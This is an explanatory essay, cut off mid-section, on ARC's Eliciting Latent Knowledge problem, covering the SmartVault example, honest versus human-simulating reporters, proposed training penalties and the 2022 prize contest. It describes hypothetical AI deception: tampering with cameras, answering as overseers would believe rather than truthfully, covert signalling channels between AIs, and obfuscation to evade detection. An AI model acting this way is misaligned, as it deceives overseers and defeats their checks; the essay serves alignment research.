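# Is eliciting latent knowledge solvable? How assessments have changed since 2021

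## The problem and what would count as solving it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot observe or check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend, posed the problem in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked for a training method that would work even under the most unfavourable assumptions, and found a way each candidate they tried could fail. Since then people have disagreed about whether the problem has a solution, partly because they mean different things by "solution".

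A model's knowledge is latent when the model has built it up to do another task. Christiano, in a talk also titled *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gave the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. To predict well, it may work out the positions and velocities of the objects on screen, although nobody asked it for either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that what matters is which facts are hidden from the person asking. They describe a drone that streams camera and laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator and the AI receive the same data, but a person can't interpret the raw laser points, so the AI may have a much better idea of what is in front of the drone.

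### The diamond in the vault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is full of devices for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the devices, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a *predictor*, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the AI carries out those actions. People judge how good the forecast videos look. Another model learns to imitate these judgements, and the AI then searches for actions whose forecast would be judged good.

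The judgements depend only on the video, so a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, does as well as a plan that stops the thief. In the blogger Scott Alexander's version, in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Alexander points out that the thief need not outwit the AI, because the training rewards a reassuring picture and helping the thief is one way to get it.

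The owner could install more cameras or send someone in to look. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but do not want to rely on it. Extra sensors may protect against simple plans but fail against very sophisticated ones. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspector's report itself. The researchers also dislike that people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

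Their alternative starts from the observation that the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. If a long and complicated plan ends with a false picture on the screen, a model with no internal trace of the falsification could hardly have predicted that picture correctly. So they propose adding a second output to the same network, a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and rejects any plan for which the answer is no, without needing to know how the theft would have worked.

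### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Training the reporter requires questions with correct answers, which people can supply only where they are sure what happened. ARC's first proposal was to let a weak AI run the vault, so that a human viewer can follow everything it does, including occasional clumsy tampering. A reporter that learns to answer correctly in these easy cases might keep answering honestly when a much stronger AI is in charge. Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer.

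But two quite different reporters would pass the training. The *direct translator* puts the predictor's conclusions about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* ignores those conclusions and uses the forecast video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, then gives that as its answer.

ARC illustrates the difference by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's diagram might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator looks through those points for the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. The human simulator carries over only the video and the actions,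 and infers the rest of the human's diagram as the human would. The table gives both reporters' answers to the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens in the vault | What the video shows | The human's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering, diamond safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No tampering, diamond stolen in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
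| Clumsy tampering, diamond stolen | The diamond, with obvious signs of a fake picture | No | No | No |
| Expert tampering, diamond stolen | The diamond, with nothing amiss | Yes, wrongly | No | Yes |

People can label the first three rows with confidence, and the two reporters give the same answers on them. Both get a perfect score in training, so it is not obvious which one gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its errors) would find. Adding cases like the last row would make things worse, because the label there records the human's mistaken belief, which only the human simulator reproduces. Any other labelling mistake also favours the human simulator, but ARC mostly sets mistakes aside because it considers the problem already hard when every label is right. If training produces the human simulator, the owner has gained nothing, because the search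 will again favour plans that fool a human viewer.

The same ambiguity arises in more everyday settings. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict in the training data is right, the model may have learned to predict either correctness or the engineer's verdict, and these differ when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prefer to call a model that predicts the verdict an "evaluation simulator", since whatever checks the answers need not be a person. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which describes a method for teaching language models to behave as they would under a better evaluator, still introduces the problem with ARC's original pair of terms.

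### The worst-case standard

For ARC, a solution is a *training strategy* (the data, objective and algorithm together) that produces an honest reporter no matter how learning shapes the predictor. The standard has two further parts.

One requirement is that the altered model run about as fast as the original, do its original job about as well, and take a similar amount of computation to train. ARC wants to remove the economic incentive to use the riskier system, and that incentive would remain if the method made honest models far more expensive.

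ARC also limits which questions the reporter has to get right. It asks only for what it calls narrow elicitation, in which the reporter answers straightforward questions that already make sense to the human and have a clear right answer. The reporter does not have to report events beyond human understanding. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance this would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They reason that if people can at least tell that they are safe and have room to grow wiser, they can leave the harder questions about what they want to their future selves.

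ARC looks for such a strategy by playing a game with two sides, which one or more researchers can play. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, such as training on easy cases and hoping the reporter generalizes to hard ones. A "breaker" responds with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might work inside, such as the two Bayes nets. The builder says what the ideal reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could just as well produce. The builder can still argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The game could end with a strategy that looks sound on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

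The builder's objection sometimes works. In *My research methodology*, an essay about using the same approach on alignment as a whole, Christiano recalls a failure story in which an AI models the world by simulating its physics in detail. The story turned out to be impossible, because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. But a less extreme version, in which the AI's model is merely lower-level or stranger than the human one, raised the same difficulty without the contradiction.

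A *counterexample* has to establish that the reporter gave a bad answer despite knowing better, and Christiano and colleagues break this into conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- The answer is clearly wrong, about something concrete. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake counts. Replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because it is unclear whether that is theft.
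- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

ARC has no formal definition of "knows" and does not expect one before the problem is solved. It relies on human judgement in each case, and argues that this does little harm while the failures being discussed are blatant. It would see a dispute over whether the AI really knew something as a sign of progress. ARC also would not accept as an example of failure a story in which the AI understands viruses, but its overseers believe that miasma causes the flu and ask it about miasma, because their concept of miasma is too loose for most answers to be clearly right or wrong.

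*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* says that worst-case reasoning allows any counterexample, however improbable. Counterexamples must still be coherent, and Christiano rejects stories that contradict something known about the world. ARC also ignores silly cases, such as a reporter that is honest except in 2022, when it answers "banana" to everything, because it expects ordinary regularisation (the standard ways of discouraging needlessly complicated solutions) to deal with them.

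The usual alternative is to try methods on existing models. ARC's main reason for not starting there is that a method may work on systems of roughly human ability but fail soon after they become more capable, when nobody has time to develop another. Present models may also be too weak to show the problem at all. Another argument is that researchers can check many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. They can also use simple imaginary cases, because a strategy meant to work everywhere has to work in those too. A worst-case solution might therefore be easier to find than one fitted to messy reality, if one exists.

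Many people object that real neural networks do not reason with tidy Bayes nets. Christiano agrees, but replies that capable networks will probably do something similar some of the time, and that he has seen no alignment method that works because a model is messy. That seems a fair defence of using simple test cases to filter methods claimed to work everywhere. It gives little guidance on how often the rejected methods would fail in practice, and ARC does not claim otherwise. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC's announcement of a contest for new strategies, says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". Christiano also acknowledged a good chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments would matter.

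### Ontology mismatch

All the counterexamples that ARC listed for its contest rely on the possibility of *ontology mismatch*, in which the predictor represents the world in concepts that do not line up with human ones. In the textbook case, a person thinks in terms of solid objects and the AI models the world as atoms. ARC considers such a clean mismatch unlikely and worries more about models whose inner workings match nothing that people have words for, as may already be true of parts of large language models. *ARC's first technical report*, the short post that announced the 2021 work, describes learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's as the core difficulty, because the translation has no obvious upper limit on its complexity. The direct translator's job gets harder as the predictor becomes more elaborate and alien, while the human simulator only ever has to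 model a human. If the mismatch is severe enough, we can no longer hope that training will settle on the honest reporter because it is the simpler of the two. The labels can be ambiguous even without a mismatch, though. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same variables, and in their formal version of the problem training can still produce the wrong reporter.

### Five things "solvable" can mean

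At least five claims have gone by the name "ELK is solvable".

1. Some training strategy exists that survives every counterexample.
2. A particular strategy, which someone can name and write down, survives every counterexample.
3. People will find such a strategy in time, before they depend on AI systems that need it.
4. Training on behaviour and feedback alone can produce an honest reporter, without anyone using information about what happens inside the model.
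5. Something short of the worst case is enough, for example a method that works on the systems people in fact build.

Finding a strategy that works would show that one exists, but a strategy could exist for decades before anyone found it. Christiano therefore gave separate odds in 2021 for a worst-case solution being possible and for major progress within a year. Any claim to have found a solution would also be provisional. ARC says it is aiming for a strategy for which "we can't think of any counterexample", which is a weaker standard than there being none. For alignment methods generally, Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break them, rather than a proof.

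A person can consistently accept one of these claims and reject another, as ARC did when it opened its contest. It was looking for a worst-case solution and had no remaining candidates, but it already suspected that better data alone would not be enough and that a successful strategy would have to "open up the black box" and take the model's structure into account. Friedl and colleagues argue that no method relying only on behaviour can guarantee honesty, and they recommend work that uses the model's internals to provide feedback.

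The belief that we can manage without a worst-case solution depends even less on whether one exists. Christiano and colleagues found two versions of this belief among alignment optimists. Some expect ELK to be easy in practice even for extremely capable systems, perhaps because honesty on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. Others expect trouble eventually, but think people can stop at weaker AIs, train them on tasks that break down into pieces a human can check, and use their help to find a more durable solution. Either group could be right even if no worst-case solution exists, and a proof that none exists would not by itself change their minds. The following sections therefore identify which claim each statement about ELK's solvability concerns.

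## ARC's view in December 2021: every known strategy fails, but a solution may exist

In December 2021 ARC knew of no training strategy that survived every counterexample, but it thought one might well exist. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the approaches known at the time "just unambiguously fail" in the worst case, but that "there isn't yet much reason to believe we are stuck". They expected significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Either outcome would have fulfilled that forecast, so they were not predicting that ELK is solvable. Their optimism rested more on what happened when they tried to repair each failed strategy.

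### Better training data

Labels from easy cases can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so ARC looked for labels that the human simulator would get wrong.

One idea is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and builds a plan around one of them. A viewer thinks of three others, finds no sign that they were used, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the viewer then contradicts the operator's label.

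Training could produce a better imitator. This reporter still uses human concepts, but it searches them as thoroughly as it can, as if a viewer had checked all hundred weaknesses. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong. The new labels therefore give the direct translator no advantage. The two reporters give different answers after training, when the vault's AI exploits something no human knows, such as a property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under innocent-looking conditions. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the imitator lacks the concepts to notice it.

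If human concepts are the limit, people could try to extend them with AI help. ARC had in mind methods such as debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and iterated amplification, in which a person and AI assistants break a hard question into easier ones. ARC set aside the problems with both methods and assumed that the assistants do science as well as they can and describe the results honestly. After spending time on the obstacles to these methods, Christiano had come to think that the worst difficulties remain even if everything else goes well.

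The remaining difficulty is cost. Scientists change their picture of the world in steps that people can follow, while gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, so there is no particular reason to expect both to acquire the same knowledge for the same effort. ARC gives the example of a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A model that predicts how a protein folds could be much cheaper to train than one that can explain why it folds that way. Since ARC wants honest models to cost only slightly more than ordinary ones, the money might run out before people have acquired the predictor's knowledge. Training could then produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within the budget.

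Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this counterexample was only plausible. Someone could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but ARC didn't see how to argue that.

A more speculative strategy, *imitative generalization*, lets people directly adopt what gradient descent learns. It searches possible changes to the human's model of the world for the one that lets people, with AI help, make the best predictions. If it works, people end up with a model as good as the predictor's. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", so people using it could predict every pixel of the video and still not know how to answer a question about the diamond. ARC came to treat this ontology mismatch as the central case.

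ARC used an analogy to explain why it did not think even this was hopeless. In the analogy, aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, a computer to run it on, and a way of turning the output into video. Discovering the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program, we could watch ourselves on the video and look for the parts of the simulation that produce us. We might manage this in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once we had it. But ARC had no description of how people would recognise the right match for any model they might be given. Without one, people could still search for a reporter that fits their labels, but the search might again return the human simulator.

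### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since several reporters can fit the same data, ARC turned to ways of making training prefer one of them. A *regularizer* adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = error on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

The positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. ARC assumes perfect labels, so both reporters have zero error and training selects the one with the smaller penalty.

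One strategy is to penalize complex reporters. This favors the direct translator over the human simulator only if specifying where each human concept appears in the predictor is simpler than modeling how a human understands the world. Under a severe ontology mismatch, it is more complex. Using a separate reporter for each kind of question doesn't solve this, because even one concept can require an arbitrarily long translation.

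A penalty on computation time looks better because the human simulator has to infer from the video what a human would conclude, while the direct translator may be able to look up what the predictor has already computed. The invented numbers below show when each penalty selects the wrong reporter, where *n* is the size of the predictor's model of the world.

- The human simulator takes 100 million bits to describe at any *n*. The direct translator takes 20*n* million.
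- The direct translator needs 2*n* billion operations per answer.
- If the training questions are easy for the human simulator, it needs 30 billion operations per answer at any *n*. If they are hard, it has to work more to keep up with a better-informed predictor and needs 30 + 3*n* billion.

| Invented figures | *n* = 1 | *n* = 10 | *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of human simulator (million bits) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
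| Length of direct translator (million bits) | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| **Complexity penalty selects** | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human simulator |
| Time for human simulator, easy questions (billion operations) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Time for human simulator, hard questions (billion operations) | 33 | 60 | 330 |
| Time for direct translator (billion operations) | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| **Time penalty selects, easy questions** | Direct translator | Direct translator | Human simulator |
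| **Time penalty selects, hard questions** | Direct translator | Direct translator | Direct translator |

The complexity penalty starts to select the human simulator once *n* passes 5. With easy questions, the time penalty does so once *n* passes 15, so combining the two helps only when *n* is between 5 and 15. At *n* = 10 with easy questions, the direct translator is 100 million bits longer but 10 billion operations faster, so it is selected if a billion operations are penalized more than 10 million bits. At *n* = 100 it is both longer and slower, so no weighting selects it. The strength λ makes no difference in any of these cases, because neither reporter makes errors that could offset the penalty.

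On hard questions, the direct translator is faster than the human simulator at every size. Christiano and colleagues therefore thought the failure of the time penalty "offers much more hope" than the earlier failures. A clever designer might find questions that force the human simulator to do a lot of computation. The predictor must already have computed the answers to these questions, and the labellers must still be able to get them right. An encrypted message, for example, would be hard for the human simulator to decode, but the predictor probably couldn't decode it either, so the direct translator would gain no advantage.

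The growth rates in the table follow a more careful example in the 2021 report, which uses the Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies according to simple rules about its neighbours. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only counts of live cells and think in terms of objects, such as one that sits still or one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length and the time it takes to find the patterns both grow in proportion to their size. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave. ARC argues that its length and running time grow more slowly, assuming that people's observations become coarser as the objects get bigger. With large enough objects, the human simulator could therefore be shorter and faster than the direct translator.

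### Penalties that use the predictor's workings

ARC next tried to exploit the order in which the predictor computes things. The predictor produces the forecast video last, and the human simulator seems to need that video. Training could therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that produced the internal values it reads, as well as for its own. Suppose a robber covers the camera with a fake screen, steals the diamond, and leaves, and the screen rips much later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, while the human simulator also needs the later computation that determines whether the viewer will ever see a rip.

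This idea fails against another robber, who first tampers with the camera so well that no clue will ever appear, and steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has tampered with the camera, the predictor may not yet have computed whether the theft happens, but it can already predict that the human will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it finds an argument that *either* the diamond is safe *or* the human will think so. If that shortcut ever helps during training, the reporter may learn it and would then miss the theft.

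ARC still found this failure encouraging. The cheating reporter looks for signs that the diamond is safe as well as signs that people will believe it is, so it may have to learn to translate the predictor's knowledge. Christiano and colleagues hoped to use imitative generalization to separate the translation from the shortcuts around it. They thought it plausible, though less likely than not, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to contain a direct translator.

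ARC also proposed a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter could work with, to favor reporters that depend on the details of one predictor. A direct translator depends on those details. To find out whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, and if someone rearranged those variables, its answers would be nonsense. A human simulator works with almost any predictor that produces a video, so it would receive a larger penalty.

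A human simulator can get around this by storing a description of its own predictor, making a few spot checks against it before each answer, and giving nonsense if they fail. This takes little time but makes the reporter longer, which might be enough to rule it out if the predictor has a long description. But a predictor built on a few laws of physics might have a short one, since it could contain an enormous number of variables that all follow the same short rules. In the invented example at *n* = 100, if those rules take 50 million bits, the human simulator with these checks needs about 150 million, still far fewer than the direct translator's 2,000 million. A real predictor would also have to describe how the world starts out, including all its information about human psychology, and that description can't be short. ARC doubted that this would be enough to make the penalty work but did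 not consider the question settled.

### Looking for inconsistent answers

The human simulator treats each situation separately, so comparing its answers across many situations might expose it. For example, people might notice that it reports obvious tampering but not hidden tampering in a nearly identical case.

A subtler sign of a human simulator is an unexplained negative correlation between its answers. In ARC's example, a certain kind of plan gives the vault's AI a 49% chance of faking the camera picture and a separate 1% chance of really stopping the thief. The predictor's estimates match these figures, but a human thinks each chance is 1%. The diamond looks safe about half the time, and the human then considers the two explanations equally likely and assumes that only one is true. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a safe diamond in about 25%, and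 both in less than 1%. If the two events were independent, both would occur in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports 49%, 1%, and about 0.5% for both, which is consistent with independence. A penalty on unexplained negative correlations would favour the direct translator.

A bad reporter could learn to adjust its answers to pass the checks, but this might take more computation than answering honestly. To fake the right correlations, the reporter has to identify where the human's estimates are wrong, which seems to require running the huge predictor many times. ARC's counterexample supposes that there is a model of intermediate size that could reveal these mistakes. If the human's model has size *N*, one of size 2*N* might be enough, and the reporter could run it many times with much less computation than it takes to translate a predictor of size 10¹² × *N*.

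Christiano and colleagues called their argument here "very far from watertight". They pointed to a result in complexity theory that a weak checker who questions two witnesses separately can verify far more than one who questions a single witness, because the two must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked. Random comparisons between situations might put a dishonest reporter in a similar position.

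But the same penalty can also count against the direct translator, which is the honest reporter. A reader of the report pointed out that if "consistent" means that the answers fit together according to the human's model of the world, only the human simulator is fully consistent. The direct translator will sometimes violate that model because the model is sometimes wrong. ARC had recognised a version of this problem and had very little idea whether it was fatal.

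### Asking why the answers are consistent

At the end of the report, Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to "examine 'reasons' for consistency", which they describe as "probably the approach to ELK we are currently most excited about". The aim is to find out what in the combined system makes a reporter's answers fit together, not just whether they do.

Humans believe that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven, and both reporters may give answers that agree with this belief. The predictor represents where the diamond is at each time and how one moment leads to the next, and the direct translator's answers agree because it reports that structure. The human simulator's answers agree because it searches for a story that a human would find coherent.

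ARC thinks of a reason, roughly, as a way of verifying that a reporter's answers are probably consistent. The most basic reason is "just because", which means running the system on many inputs and seeing that the answers agree. A better reason would be quicker to check. For example, one neuron in the predictor might represent "diamond in the room at ten minutes" and another "diamond in the room at eleven minutes", with a strong connection between them. Someone who knew this could explain why the answers agree without running the whole model. Training would then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and would penalise the pair according to the reason.

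ARC suggested several ways of doing this. One was to favor short reasons during training, in the hope that the direct translator's consistency follows simply from local facts about the predictor. The human simulator's consistency would need a longer explanation, running from the predictor to the patterns in the video and then to the human's conclusions. Another was to favor reasons that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter, although ARC did not know how to define this.

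The most philosophical version treats a reason as evidence that the predictor and the human are modeling the same world and that the reporter has matched their concepts correctly. The test compares how likely such a reason is under this hypothesis with how likely it is for a random reporter. If only one reporter in a million were correct to begin with (an invented figure), the reason would have to be roughly a million times more likely under the hypothesis to make it credible. The human simulator should fail this test because its internal search for coherent stories already explains why its answers agree.

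This idea seemed less broken than the other penalties because it directly targets what separates the two reporters. The other penalties measure properties such as length or running time, which only tend to go with dishonesty and can sometimes be greater in an honest reporter. Cheating might also be harder, because if a bad reporter passes the checks by working out how to satisfy the training process, those calculations will often help explain its success, and training could penalise them.

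However, ARC could not yet say what a reason is, or exactly what to do with one. It described its favourite ideas as more complex and less concrete than the others, but without clear counterexamples. The lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody can construct a detailed failure for a strategy that lacks details. ARC expected the notion of a reason to become clearer as researchers tried to build algorithms around it, and later put much of its own effort into this.

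### What a list of failures can show

By the worst-case standard, one coherent counterexample rules out a strategy, and some failures apply to many proposals. For example, ARC believed that essentially every way of penalising complexity fails if the predictor is very large, so a researcher with a new version of that penalty has good reason not to pursue it.

The list leaves open whether some other strategy works. In its announcement of a contest for new ideas, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that it had explored only a small fraction of the possible strategies. The published ones were not a fair sample of those it had considered, because Christiano and colleagues chose relatively simple proposals to explain their method and their reasons for moving on to more complicated ones. When ARC announced the report, it described the report's main contribution as a collection of approaches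 and a more precise discussion of why the problem seems difficult.

Several of the counterexamples also depended on unproven assumptions, such as that people could not do enough science within the budget, or that a reporter could fake consistency with little computation. The contest rules required a new strategy to handle all the awkward features at once, but let entrants argue that some of the features were impossible or could not occur together. If an entrant had proved such a conflict, a strategy that ARC had rejected might have become viable again.

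A formal result could settle more, because one theorem can cover a whole class of training methods. To allow such theorems, Friedl and colleagues have since expressed the problem in causal influence diagrams, which map how an AI's training environment, observations and actions affect one another. ARC had no equivalent in 2021. It said that if the problem has a fundamental difficulty, nobody had yet found a counterexample that cleanly captured it.

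ARC saw reason for hope. It had first thought the core of the problem was finding *any* training objective that prefers the direct translator. By the time of the report, several penalties could do this in the simplest cases, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that "it no longer seems clear whether there is any fundamental difficulty at all". They saw a series of technical problems with particular methods, and expected that if they got stuck, it would be on a quite different problem.

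I would expect to see much the same progress if no solution existed, though.

Researchers could keep adding penalties that rule out some bad reporters, and keep finding counterexamples with more sophisticated ones, without ever finishing. The record therefore supports calling the problem open, but it supports calling it hard only in the sense that the obvious methods do not work.

All these rounds assume that the predictor reasons in a fairly simple way within an unfamiliar model of the world. A real predictor might also train smaller models inside itself or make plans, and each of these could hold knowledge that also needs eliciting. Christiano and colleagues did not know whether the simpler case made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty. They had rough ideas for the rest but wanted to solve the simpler case before developing them.

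A strategy that fails in the worst case may still be useful. If ARC had been asked to make a powerful AI safer at short notice, it would have trained many reporters with different data and different combinations of the penalties, and rejected any action if even one of them reported tampering. ARC thought this might well work in practice for the simpler case, but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that do their own learning or planning. One reader of a draft remarked that ARC seemed to consider most of the failed ideas helpful on balance.

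Other early replies tried to extend the game. One reader proposed an extra output for the question "Am I tricking you?" Another proposed a "terrifier", which would look for the additional sensor whose readings would most alarm a human reviewer. Some of the first outside proposals also relied on extra sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds that predicting every sensor may be little harder than predicting one, so a reporter could simulate a human who sees all the readings.

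In their replies, a few readers questioned whether ELK had a solution. One asked how hard it might be in terms of complexity theory, and whether there was any evidence that it is decidable, meaning that some algorithm could solve it in every case. Another said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, was quite sceptical that worst-case ELK has a solution, and was instead trying to encourage ways of building AI whose thinking resembles human thinking, to make the worst case less likely.

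## The 2022 prize contest and what ARC concluded from it

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes to anyone who could play the builder in its game and force the breaker to come up with a new counterexample, even if their strategy did not solve ELK. ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that handled every counterexample ARC had already published, and $50,000 for one that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

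If several people sent in similar ideas during the contest, ARC could post the idea with a counterexample that later entrants also had to handle. The opening list already had nine awkward features of the world, taken from the 2021 report and a later post. ARC also told entrants that if a strategy trains a model to score well on some measure, the breaker will suppose that the model learns to do whatever scores best. The builder then has to explain why this can't happen or why it does no harm. Many of the counterexamples below work this way.

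A prize therefore meant that a proposal handled the counterexamples already published. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the post that announced the winners, gives a new counterexample to every family of winning ideas.

ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. In the first round, for entries sent before 14 January, ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded more than a quarter of the money. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* adds that Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so the amounts only roughly reflect what it thought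 of each idea.

### Rewarding informative answers

The human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while the direct translator's answer also depends on what really happened. Several entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or react more strongly to changes in the predictor's state.

But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers too, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a viewer would think possible. Its answers then vary widely but have nothing to do with what happened. ARC's list already covered this trick, so the best versions of the idea earned only $1,000.

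The most popular winning idea was to reward answers that help another AI. It accounts for 16 of the 29 entries that ARC lists by name under the winning ideas. Usually the second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the values inside the predictor, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. In other versions the second AI predicts later observations, or tries to defend the sensors or tamper with them. The idea is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power, because a weak AI can use an honest answer straight away but may be unable to extract any information about the predictor from random-looking answers.

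Two AIs that train together may develop a private code. A person would usually find several answers equally acceptable, so the reporter can use its choice among them to pass on information unrelated to their plain meaning. ARC believes such channels are essentially always available and did not count their existence as a substantive new assumption. Entrants whose proposals failed for this reason received an honorable mention.

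Other proposals tried to close the channels by limiting the reporter to a small set of possible answers and requiring those answers to be consistent, so that it could not invent each one independently. To find counterexamples to these proposals, ARC had to assume that the camera footage leaves some facts unsettled, and that the reporter can easily use its claims about them as signals. ARC's extreme example of such a fact is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, and the owner could avoid that problem by not asking about it. But where tampering is possible, the footage leaves many facts unsettled, including whether tampering has occurred. The reporter might then answer the owner's most important question in whichever way best suits its signaling. ARC called what it had to assume here a substantive additional assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals it could not break without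 it.

Rewarding answers that help a *person* predict the video doesn't work either, because the human simulator's answers are more useful to a person than true answers are. They describe a world that behaves as the person expects.

A related proposal gives the predictor a use for honest answers. Partway through its work, the predictor can describe the situation in human terms to a helper AI, which reasons about it as a very capable human would and returns its conclusions. A human simulator gains nothing from this, because it has to do the helper's reasoning itself to produce its answers. An honest translator might save a lot of computation, but the predictor might save even more by describing a fictitious scene. For example, it could describe a room containing a computer whose output is very important, so that the helper works through whatever calculation the predictor needs. ARC argued that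 this would be close to the best possible use of the helper under two fairly strong conditions: the predictor could choose the calculation freely, and the helper spent nearly all its effort on it.

### Limiting what the reporter can read

Like ARC in 2021, several winners tried to exploit the human simulator's need for the forecast video. They did this by restricting how much of the predictor the reporter can read. Some counted how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter used. Others trained a second model to reconstruct the video from those values, and penalized the reporter if the reconstruction succeeded. ARC's answer to these proposals depended on who chooses the values.

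- **The reporter chooses, case by case.** Sometimes fewer values are enough to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true, and in those cases the reporter will be dishonest. This is almost the same failure that ARC had described in 2021 for a penalty on late computations, so it needed hardly any extra pessimism. ARC was unsure whether such proposals deserved a prize, but most of them had other ingredients that took more work to break.
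- **The designer fixes a small set for each question.** This requires the predictor to keep each kind of fact in a predictable place. A predictor that keeps a list of claims in some internal language might store a fact wherever there is room, depending on what it noticed first. The reporter would then be unable to answer most questions. ARC had to assume that the predictor has no predictable local structure.
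- **Chance decides.** One could give each of many reporters a random subset, and hope that some subsets allow translation but not simulation. If the human simulator needs far fewer values than the direct translator, almost every subset that is large enough for the translator will also be large enough for the simulator. More elaborate ways of choosing at random might help somewhat, but ARC expected them to fail in the same way.

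Adam Jermyn, Nicholas Schiefer and an entrant known only as "P" proposed compressing the predictor's state before passing it to the reporter. A separate model would keep the information the reporter needs to answer a large set of questions and discard what it would need to reconstruct the video. They hoped the reporter could still answer honestly but would no longer have enough information to infer what a viewer believes.

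ARC's counterexample is that the compressor might simulate a human. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely things, as Morse code does with letters. The compressor could estimate how likely a human would consider each possible set of answers and build its code around those estimates, which would copy the human's mistakes. This code would compress better than any that allows direct translation, because it discards everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a human.

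This seems to me the weakest counterexample in the contest. The most obvious way to build such a code is to list every possible world, and just 50 independent yes-or-no facts allow more than a quadrillion of them. ARC knew of shortcuts for some settings, but said it wasn't clear that the counterexample is computationally feasible, and that the proposal "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". In practice, ARC expected the best compressor to translate directly in some places and imitate humans in others. So the counterexample defeats the proposal only if we also make the pessimistic assumption that the ideal code can be approximated with little compute.

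Some entrants tried instead to find a model of human beliefs inside the reporter. For example, they might train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal values, and penalize the reporter if this worked. But training could select a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can adapt it to anything else. ARC pointed to cryptographers' work on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of rewriting a program that would hide how it works without changing what it does. Many researchers consider this possible, and ARC thought that much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it had received. Scrambling makes the human simulator more complex and slower, but ARC's test cases let the unscrambled version be simpler and faster than the direct translator by any margin, so the scrambled version can still be simpler and faster too. These proposals received honorable mentions.

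### Comparing nearby situations

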